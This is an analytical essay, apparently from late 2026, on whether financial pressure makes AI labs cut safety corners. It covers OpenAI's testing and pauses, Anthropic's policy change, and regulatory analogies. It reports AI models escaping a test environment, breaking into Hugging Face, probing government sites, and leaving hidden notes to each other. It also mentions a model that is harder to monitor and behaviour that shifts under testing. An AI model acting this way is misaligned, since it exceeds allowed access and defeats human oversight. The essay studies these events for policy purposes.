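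The growth reading is more convincing for 2027 than for later years. If OpenAI can raise $40 billion by selling a tenth of its shares, even after a crash in its value, it is not about to close. But a crash would probably come with weak sales, which would increase the amount OpenAI needed just as its shares became harder to sell. It would then have to raise a similar sum the next year, and the year after. OpenAI is therefore under some survival pressure, probably moderate, and is the only one of these labs that clearly is. Its cash balance could change that judgment in either direction.

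A richer company might also buy OpenAI before it ran out of money. Customers and staff might barely notice, but the present managers could lose their jobs and the owners most of their investment, so they would have nearly as much reason to avoid a sale as to avoid bankruptcy. Hoping for a sale could also make them more cautious, since a serious accident would lower the price. Rose made this point about failing airlines that hoped to merge.

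## What AI labs decided when safety evidence meant delay

People who tested OpenAI's models accused the company of haste more than a year before investors began to complain about its growth. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025).

### Shorter tests in 2025

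Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, someone who knew about that work said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. One person involved said the company wanted o3 out faster because there was more demand for it. A current tester called the shorter tests "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

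OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model that staff continue to train. OpenAI said that these were almost identical to the versions it released. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety policy.

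Both accounts could be true. A six-day test would have to work ten times as fast to find a danger that once took 60 days. Automation can easily provide that speedup when testers put thousands of known questions to a model. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to ask about, which may be why the GPT-4 testers needed two months. Neither side published what the shorter tests had missed, so outsiders can't tell how much safety OpenAI lost.

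The threat of financial failure does not explain the shorter tests well. OpenAI had just agreed a funding round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, so it was less likely to run out of money than it had been for some time. The testers attributed the shorter tests to demand and competition. Whatever the motive, a shorter test can make a model look safer than it is, just as the pump maker's smaller test could make its pump look safer than it was.

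### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's finances were weaker by the summer of 2026, when it had to decide whether to slow down. In July some of its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main decisions followed over the next three months:

- After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.
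- On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On August 18, it disclosed the two-week pause in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold.
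- On August 28, it restarted that run. Four days later it concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold but was safe enough to release, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains.
- On September 3, it released Astra to a limited group of organizations and promised wider access within days.
- On September 25, it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it said that it had paused training of its latest models again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
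- On October 1, it resumed training after an 11-day halt, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

In its September statement, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. An 11-day halt ending on October 1 would have begun on September 20, five days before the announcement. But Condon says the decision came after the September 25 disclosure, in which case the halt lasted about six days. The public did not learn that training had resumed until October 23, when OpenAI said it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

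In the week of the August announcement, OpenAI's slower growth and wider losses in the second quarter unnerved investors, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Anthropic's revenue had just overtaken OpenAI's for the first time, The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reported. OpenAI's growth was slow only by comparison, since its annualized revenue had tripled in a year, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that a planned listing and stronger rivals would normally push a lab to speed up. OpenAI slowed down instead, which shows that financial pressure does not always produce haste.

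The case isn't a strong test of that theory, though, because OpenAI's finances were not yet at their worst. Its funding round stalled later, in the autumn, and Brockman told staff to favor early revenue in December. Nobody yet knows how the company would respond to the same safety evidence if it had less money.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Outsiders can check only parts of this claim. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Even the higher figure equals about three hours of OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2026.

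Monitoring costs more and continues after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. If the monitored part of a training run costs $500 million, monitoring adds about $100 million. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that the company had also moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

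Lost sales could have been the largest cost. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first said the model might be critical. If all 27 days were delay, and the model added $20 billion to annualized revenue, as in the earlier example of a delayed launch, OpenAI would have lost about $1.5 billion, or 12 days of cash burn. But the company never gave an earlier release date, so the delay may have been shorter.

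The run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so the pause did not delay the version released in September. 刘, a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would affect later releases and a new model was still coming soon. OpenAI also kept selling and improving its existing products. Such a pause is much easier to afford than the pump maker's, which would have held up the company's only source of income.

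OpenAI could also release Astra in stages. It limited the most powerful hacking features to a small group of trusted testers while it prepared to sell the rest of the model. A manufacturer of infusion pumps can hardly release a product this way. A lab can withdraw a feature within hours if something goes wrong, so it can act on a safety concern without giving up all the revenue from the model.

### The part played by a preset threshold

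A safety framework is an AI lab's published policy on which safeguards it must have, depending on what its models can do. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under this framework, a model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

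At that point, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whatever the plans for release. This is weaker than the commitment to pause development that Forlini describes. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI had therefore decided in advance which finding would call for stronger safeguards, but its leaders still decided when the safeguards were strong enough.

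The threshold probably did not start the slowdown either. OpenAI staff told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, and the finding about Astra came only at the end of that week. The break-in is the more likely trigger, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it.

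The written definition of "critical" mattered more for Astra itself. Without it, OpenAI's managers could have argued for weeks about whether Astra's results were bad enough to slow down for. Instead, OpenAI reached its conclusion one evening and published it the next day, acting on a suspicion without waiting for proof. By contrast, when Silicon Valley Bank's own measure of risk crossed a limit, the bank changed the assumptions behind the measure.

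However, OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. It announced the change on August 18, as its models were reaching the levels the framework describes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Revising a limit just as a product reaches it invites suspicion. OpenAI has said the new version will add safeguards for both training and release, which would make it stricter. The new version could also set the critical level higher, but nobody can tell until the text is published.

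### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI based its decision to release Astra largely on comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. In another test, the models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

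The second result does not rule out failures. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests and saw none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests, to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

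However, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company called the decline serious but released the model anyway. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their own leading models in the week of the launch, and by then OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The published documents fit two explanations of the decision. OpenAI's managers may have judged that Astra's better behavior outweighed the weaker monitoring, or they may have accepted somewhat more risk than they would have without rivals or impatient shareholders.

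### Whether safety was a convenient reason

Some people online doubted that safety was the real reason for the August pause. 刘 quotes the suspicion that "paused for safety" could become the standard excuse when a training run goes badly, since outsiders can hardly tell a safety pause from a failing run. Others called the pause marketing.

Hardware problems may also account for some of the delay to the company's largest models. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that he had heard of a difficult start with new Nvidia hardware, which might have made it harder to release very large models in time but was now over. Brockman replied, "Yes, yes," without making clear which part he was confirming.

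OpenAI restarted the held-back run ten days after announcing the pause, and Astra sold well when it came out, so a failed training run doesn't explain the pause very well. Marketing is also a weak explanation, because OpenAI halted training again in September and admitted to a new set of incidents, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. Moving a quarter of the production engineers would also take a lot of effort if publicity were the only goal.

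But OpenAI could have had sound business reasons for caution. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that "Safety is the product", because a company selling unreliable AI agents won't last long. According to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026), Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing dangerous models, but he also thought that more researchers would have left without it. OpenAI had already lost its head of ethics and several people who had led its safety work, including Heidecke. Lawmakers were also pressing the labs to slow down.

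A lab can have financial motives for pausing and still sincerely care about safety, but those motives help predict what it will do. A company can gain by waiting if the delay improves its chance of funding. After a public break-in, customers, staff and investors may all have preferred a lab that stopped to fix the problem, which would have given OpenAI a financial reason to pause. It might not have that reason the next time it finds a danger privately.

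### The postponed listing

On September 11, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

OpenAI's postponement of its listing is weak evidence that it put safety ahead of money, even though a listing could have raised a great deal. The New York Times had reported in June, before the break-in, that the company was leaning toward waiting until 2027. A top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled, and markets were still unsettled in September. A listing would also have obliged OpenAI to publish detailed accounts when Anthropic's looked much better.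 Safety may have strengthened a decision that OpenAI was already close to making for these other reasons.

### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic had promised more than OpenAI. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in the new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

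Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, the company would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

Whether one lab's pause makes the world less safe depends on how much it changes what rivals do. Suppose three labs each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster with their next model, and one of them can cut its own chance to 0.4% by pausing. The total risk falls from about 6% to about 4.4%. The pause would do harm overall only if the other two labs' chances each rose from 2% to more than 2.8%, perhaps because customers moved to them and they grew faster. That could happen, but Anthropic's argument holds only if the effect is roughly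 this large. If rivals carried on as before, the pause would still reduce the total risk.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that he understood the change but worried about replacing firm thresholds with a sliding scale. Danger could then grow gradually without reaching a point that forces a decision. Another objection is that a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive. If a lab withdraws the promise when competition intensifies, outsiders learn that they should not have relied on it. Anthropic could answer that an honest policy is better than a promise it no longer expects to keep.

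Financial need explains the change badly. Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month. At the rate of its first-quarter operating loss, that money alone would have lasted more than four years. Its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and You and Bye report that it more than tripled again in the first quarter of 2026. Competition is the reason that Anthropic itself gave, and the figures give no cause to doubt it. (A lab that has ordered years of computing on the assumption of rapid growth does have more to lose from a pause than its bank balance suggests.)

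By August, Anthropic had become the richer company and OpenAI was losing ground, but OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not. Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards set out there. It also had safety evidence to consider, since its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests in which staff had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

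This comparison is the best evidence in these cases that weak finances don't lead directly to haste, but it covers only two companies. OpenAI's models had escaped a closed environment, while Anthropic's had used access that someone left open, so the two labs may reasonably have drawn different conclusions about their own safeguards.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A lab may release a model before reporting on its safety tests even when money is not a constraint. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of $100 billion in 2024. In 2023 Google told the White House that it would publish reports on safety tests for all significant new public models. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual report. Google published a short version on April 16, and outside experts complained that it contained little detail.

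Google said that the March version was an experimental release, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge, and the company replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

If Google did test the model before releasing it, the delay in publishing the results kept them from outsiders but not from Google's managers. That is less serious than OpenAI shortening its tests. But writing up finished tests costs little, and a company with Alphabet's profits could easily have held the model back for three weeks. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI at the time, so competition is the obvious explanation. If a nearly bankrupt lab had done the same, many people would have blamed its finances.

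### What departing staff said

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Ma reports that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly in developing ever more capable systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered the current models low-risk. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development across the industry and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company.

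David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, 2026). The pauses support the second claim, but they don't contradict Robinson, because a company can stop after a public incident and still discourage people from raising problems earlier.

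Events before the July break-in give his complaint some support. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes for months on a message board the staff didn't know existed. OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered most dangerous. When Stratechery's interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't used its models to test its own defenses sooner, Brockman said that earlier models would have found much less, and that some of its best engineers had begun building a more secure environment early in the year. Priorities seem to have been the obstacle, since OpenAI paid for wider monitoring as soon as it decided it needed it.

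In April 2025, a former employee told Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. This resembles the restricted flow of information in threat rigidity, but money was plentiful at the time, and many companies are secretive.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, because those who think the lab is careful tend to stay, and those who stay may own shares that make them reluctant to criticize it. The testimony is good evidence that informed people disagreed with their managers about safety, but none of the people who gave it described a manager who shortened a test or released a model because the company might otherwise run out of money.

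### Competition, money and the steps of the decision

Competition explains more of these decisions than the threat of financial failure does. OpenAI had fresh funding when it shortened its tests, as did Anthropic when it dropped its promise, and Google had never needed any. The one lab that faced some threat of failure made the longest public pauses. But only a handful of decisions are on record, and the pauses followed a dramatic incident, so these cases can't establish that financial weakness makes a lab careful.

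The two pressures are also hard to separate at a company like OpenAI, whose funding depends on keeping up with its rivals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given a third reason for speed. He argues that the world needs powerful AI to defend itself against dangerous AI, but warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Sarepta similarly argued that patients would lose muscle during a pause. If delay does cause harm, a careful lab may make the same choice as a desperate one.

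| Decision | Lab's finances at the time | Step of the safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens its tests (2025) | New funding | What to test |
| Google publishes its safety document late (2025) | Very large profits | Reporting the results |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | New funding | The threshold for action |
| OpenAI pauses training (July to October 2026) | Large losses and disappointed investors | Whether to wait, and how much to spend on safeguards |
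| OpenAI releases Astra (September 2026) | Large losses and disappointed investors | Interpreting the results, or the threshold |
| OpenAI rules out a listing in 2026 | Large losses and unsettled markets | Who has power over later decisions |

The resignations are relevant mainly to who decides, because the people who left had evidence or expertise but could not overrule their managers. Astra's release is the hardest decision to classify. OpenAI published its test results and its conclusion that the remaining risk was low enough, but it gave no figure for that risk or for the most it would accept. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company changed its estimate of the risk or its limit on acceptable risk.

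## Rules that protect safety decisions from a firm's finances

OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra was safe enough to release. Airlines, banks, drug companies and nuclear operators have less freedom to make such decisions, partly because governments have seen how these firms act when money runs short. Some rules require more inspectors, some give the decision to someone else, and some require the firm to set money aside before it gets into financial trouble.

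### More inspection for airlines in trouble

A new US airline must show the Department of Transportation that it has enough money, including a quarter of its first year's operating costs. After that, FAA inspectors are supposed to watch an airline more closely if its finances weaken. Under a scoring system from 2006, they check whether it is putting off optional spending such as training, selling assets or losing valuable suppliers. An airline that does all three gets a 1 or 2 out of 10 for financial stability. If an airline's total score is low, inspectors must start a formal review of its risks, according to the NTSB staff report *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008).

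Extra inspections can reveal a skipped repair whether managers misjudged the danger, accepted it or couldn't pay for the work. But the evidence that these inspections help is weak. Large passenger airlines had no fatal crashes in the three years before June 2005, when inspectors were watching those in or near bankruptcy more closely. Groff also repeats Rose's suggestion that FAA scrutiny weakens the link between finances and accidents. Neither point is based on a comparison of similar airlines with and without the extra inspections.

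The failures are better documented. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors did not complete 938 of the 3,541 inspections they had planned for 2003 at the five large airlines that the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined. Of those, 516 were in areas where inspectors had already identified risks. The FAA's database did not list one bankrupt airline as bankrupt for six of the first seven months of its bankruptcy. Inspectors also spent at most 7% of their time on night inspections, although airlines do up to 90% of their maintenance overnight.

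Inspectors for three of the five airlines were reluctant to record a risk at all, because doing so would have committed them to more inspections than they could complete in a year. Some closely monitored bank lenders resisted downgrading their borrowers for a similar reason. Even at the regulator, people may stop reporting problems if reporting them automatically creates more work.

Chalk's Ocean Airways, a small seaplane airline, had cancelled several flights for maintenance when an analyst at the Department of Transportation asked the airline's FAA inspector about its safety record. The analyst then put off a ruling, partly because another company might soon buy the airline, and the FAA left its inspections unchanged. In December 2005, a wing with badly repaired fatigue cracks came off one of the airline's planes near Miami, and all 20 people aboard died. Groff concluded that the FAA's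 guidance had called for closer surveillance because of the airline's finances and staff turnover.

The scoring system did not solve the problem. *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes*, a December 2017 audit, found that inspectors hesitated to use the financial tool because they didn't know enough about airlines' finances. In *Perspectives on Maintaining Safety and Enhancing Oversight*, Hampton (2018) describes a regional airline whose share price collapsed and whose pilots were leaving before it went bankrupt. Its inspectors knew about these problems but attributed much of them to a merger. Finances are also a poor guide to which airlines need watching. The FAA once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers" but found it couldn't defend the ratings.

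A regulator can be short of money and staff too. In 2026 auditors found that a third of the posts in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines were vacant, and that the office had done some inspections by video or other remote means, according to AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United*.

### Acting before a bank fails

In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, and some of these banks made risky investments with insured deposits. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls, while its owners still have money to lose. The rules measure capital with several ratios, the simplest of which is core capital as a share of total assets.

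| Core capital / total assets | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | No restrictions |
| 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Under 4% | It must submit a plan to raise capital, and regulators limit its growth |
| Under 3% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| 2% or less (a slightly different measure of capital) | Regulators normally have 90 days to take control of the bank |

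Aggarwal and Jacques (2001), in *The impact of FDICIA and prompt corrective action on bank capital and risk*, found that banks raised their capital ratios after FDICIA passed without taking on more credit risk to compensate. Banks were also recovering from a recession at the time, which may explain part of the increase.

The rules did much worse in the next crisis. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every failed bank that had come under these restrictions because of falling capital had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not come under them. Part of the reason is that a bank's accounts can overstate what its assets are worth. If a bank reports $1 billion of assets and $20 million of capital, it is at the 2% line, but if those assets are worth 5% less than reported, it is already $30 million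 short.

Silicon Valley Bank met the standard for a well-capitalized bank until just before it failed, because its capital ratio left out most of its losses on bonds. Rules that take effect at a fixed threshold are only as reliable as the figures they use, and weak banks' figures tend to be the least reliable.

### Letting outsiders watch a drug trial

A drug company running a large trial often appoints an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians. The board sees which patients got the drug and how they are doing. The company's staff don't see this information, so managers can't interpret the results too hopefully.

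The board usually agrees in advance on how strong the evidence must be to stop a trial. Under one common rule for a trial with five equally spaced looks at the data, the board would stop for benefit at the first look only if chance alone would produce so large a difference at most about five times in a million. By the last look, the threshold rises to four times in a hundred. Boards generally need less evidence to stop a trial for harm.

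A monitoring board can normally only recommend stopping a trial, and the company decides whether to do so. The FDA can order a halt, and a hospital's ethics committee can withdraw its approval of the trial at that hospital. US rules require a monitoring board only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent.

Companies do act on bad news from these boards. In December 2006 the board for a Pfizer trial of the cholesterol drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking it and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer abandoned the drug within a day, although the company had spent about $800 million on it and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier. However, Pfizer could afford the loss, as Merck could with Vioxx.

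By contrast, Orexigen, a small company that depended on the weight-loss drug Contrave, published confidential interim results from a trial of the drug's effects on the heart. It did so in March 2015, in connection with a patent, when the trial was a quarter complete. Patients taking Contrave had had 41% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. By the halfway point the difference had shrunk to 12%, which could easily be chance. The early publication compromised the trial, which ended without an answer. Orexigen went bankrupt in 2018.

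A board also can't make a company keep funding a trial. The sponsor of CONVINCE, a large trial of a blood pressure drug, closed it two years early for commercial reasons.

### Money set aside in advance

The owner of Three Mile Island had $300 million of property insurance when one of its reactors partly melted in 1979. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and work slowed while the company looked for the rest of the money. US nuclear operators must now normally carry $1.06 billion of insurance for each site, and must spend any payout first on making the reactor safe. They must also show that they can pay for dismantling their reactors, usually through a trust fund outside the company's control.

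These funds protect the public even if the operator goes bankrupt, but their value depends on markets. After the 2008 crash, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owners of 18 plants how they would make up shortfalls. The trusts also pay for closing a reactor, not for inspecting it while it runs. A fund for testing would better address the pump maker's problem. If its investors had reserved $12 million for repeat tests, the company could have afforded its three-month delay, though it would have had less to spend on everything else from the start.

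Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer can charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar guarantee. Afterwards, small producers did less environmental damage and produced less, and larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. This is good evidence that financial guarantees can change behavior, partly by driving out firms that can't afford them.

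Insurance works less well for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. After a nuclear accident that exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, the operators of all roughly 95 US reactors must contribute, which brings the total available for compensation to about $16 billion. Five AI labs would have to promise about $3 billion each to raise a similar amount, and a lab near failure might be unable to pay.

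### Thresholds, trustees and evaluators at AI labs

AI labs have versions of most of these safeguards, but nearly all are voluntary. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Closest counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preset thresholds in safety frameworks | Capital limits for banks | In use, but the labs write the limits |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trial monitoring boards | In use |
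| Outside evaluators inside the lab | Airline inspectors | In use at Anthropic; a legal requirement is only proposed |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None | Anthropic has adopted 14 days; 60 to 90 days by law is only proposed |
| Government power to block training or release | An FDA halt to a drug trial | Only proposed |

OpenAI's use of its own threshold in August 2026 suggests that a written limit can speed up a decision. But a lab can revise its framework or drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, whereas a bank can't change the 2% limit. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California can fine a lab up to $1 million for a violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

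Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly, Fortune reported in October 2026. This should make the directors, who oversee the managers, less dependent on investors who want a quick release. But the trustees don't rule on particular models, and the company can amend the arrangement. Directors can also disregard warnings, as MF Global's board did when it raised the limit after hearing the risk officer's concerns.

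A formal power can also be hard to use. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, but he returned five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board had accused him of a lack of candor, not of ignoring a safety test, but directors who want to delay a valuable model could face the same threat.

Outside evaluators make it harder for a lab to cut its testing unnoticed. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR. A month later METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR can publish a warning, but it has no authority to stop a release, and it is there because Anthropic invited it.

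### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei proposed a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. The speed limit would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. None of the five elements directly addresses a lab's finances.

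The wait would not stop a lab from selling the new model, so its main cost is slower research. Suppose a new model lets researchers work s times as fast as the old one, which they keep using during a wait of W days. The lab then loses

W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by about 3 days and a 90-day wait by 18. If it triples the speed, the delays are about 9 and 60 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while models improve slowly, but much more when they begin to speed up their own development, which is the danger the rule is meant to limit.

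Anthropic chose only 14 days for itself, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to competition and investors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic had raised over $100 billion that month, so it could afford the delay.

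### A delay that binds every lab

If only one lab delays a release, its sales come later, and its customers and investors may move to a rival that didn't wait. If every lab delays, sales still come later, but the risk of losing customers and investors to a rival mostly disappears.

Suppose two equal labs are each worth 100 if both launch now and 95 if both wait three months. If only one waits, it is worth 70 and its rival 120. A lab loses 30 by waiting alone but only 5 if both wait. Suppose also that each early launch has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs each lab 50, because the public blames the whole industry, and that waiting removes this risk.

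| | Other lab launches | Other lab waits |
|---|---|---|
| This lab launches | 90 | 115 |
| This lab waits | 65 | 95 |

Each lab gains by launching whatever the other does, so both launch and end up with 90, when they would have had 95 if both had waited. A law that makes both wait leaves each better off. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a slowdown by one side alone doesn't work. The labs can't easily agree between themselves to wait, because a contract between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law.

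A joint delay matters most for a lab under survival pressure. In the launch-or-delay calculation, the main danger of waiting was a lower chance of funding, and investors have less reason to abandon a lab that has not fallen behind its rivals. But investors could still leave the industry altogether, and the lab must keep paying for staff and computers. At OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2027, three months of waiting would cost $10 billion, even if its rivals waited too.

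Amodei gives a simpler argument for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large labs can afford its fixed costs, while startups and companies with many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

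Sacks is right about fixed costs. If compliance costs $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualized revenue, while a startup with $100 million of revenue would pay half of its revenue. Congress could weaken this objection by exempting firms below a certain size. But the exemption might leave out some models that concern safety advocates, who, VandeHei and Allen note, also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

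A bipartisan bill from June would require audits of four leading AI labs twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Congress has passed neither proposal. The labs signed an accord at the White House in September, but it is voluntary. Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) argues that nobody has yet settled what "pacing" AI would mean or how to enforce it.

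A US law would also not cover Chinese labs, which could gain customers and ground just as a single rival does in the example. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. But a domestic slowdown might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.
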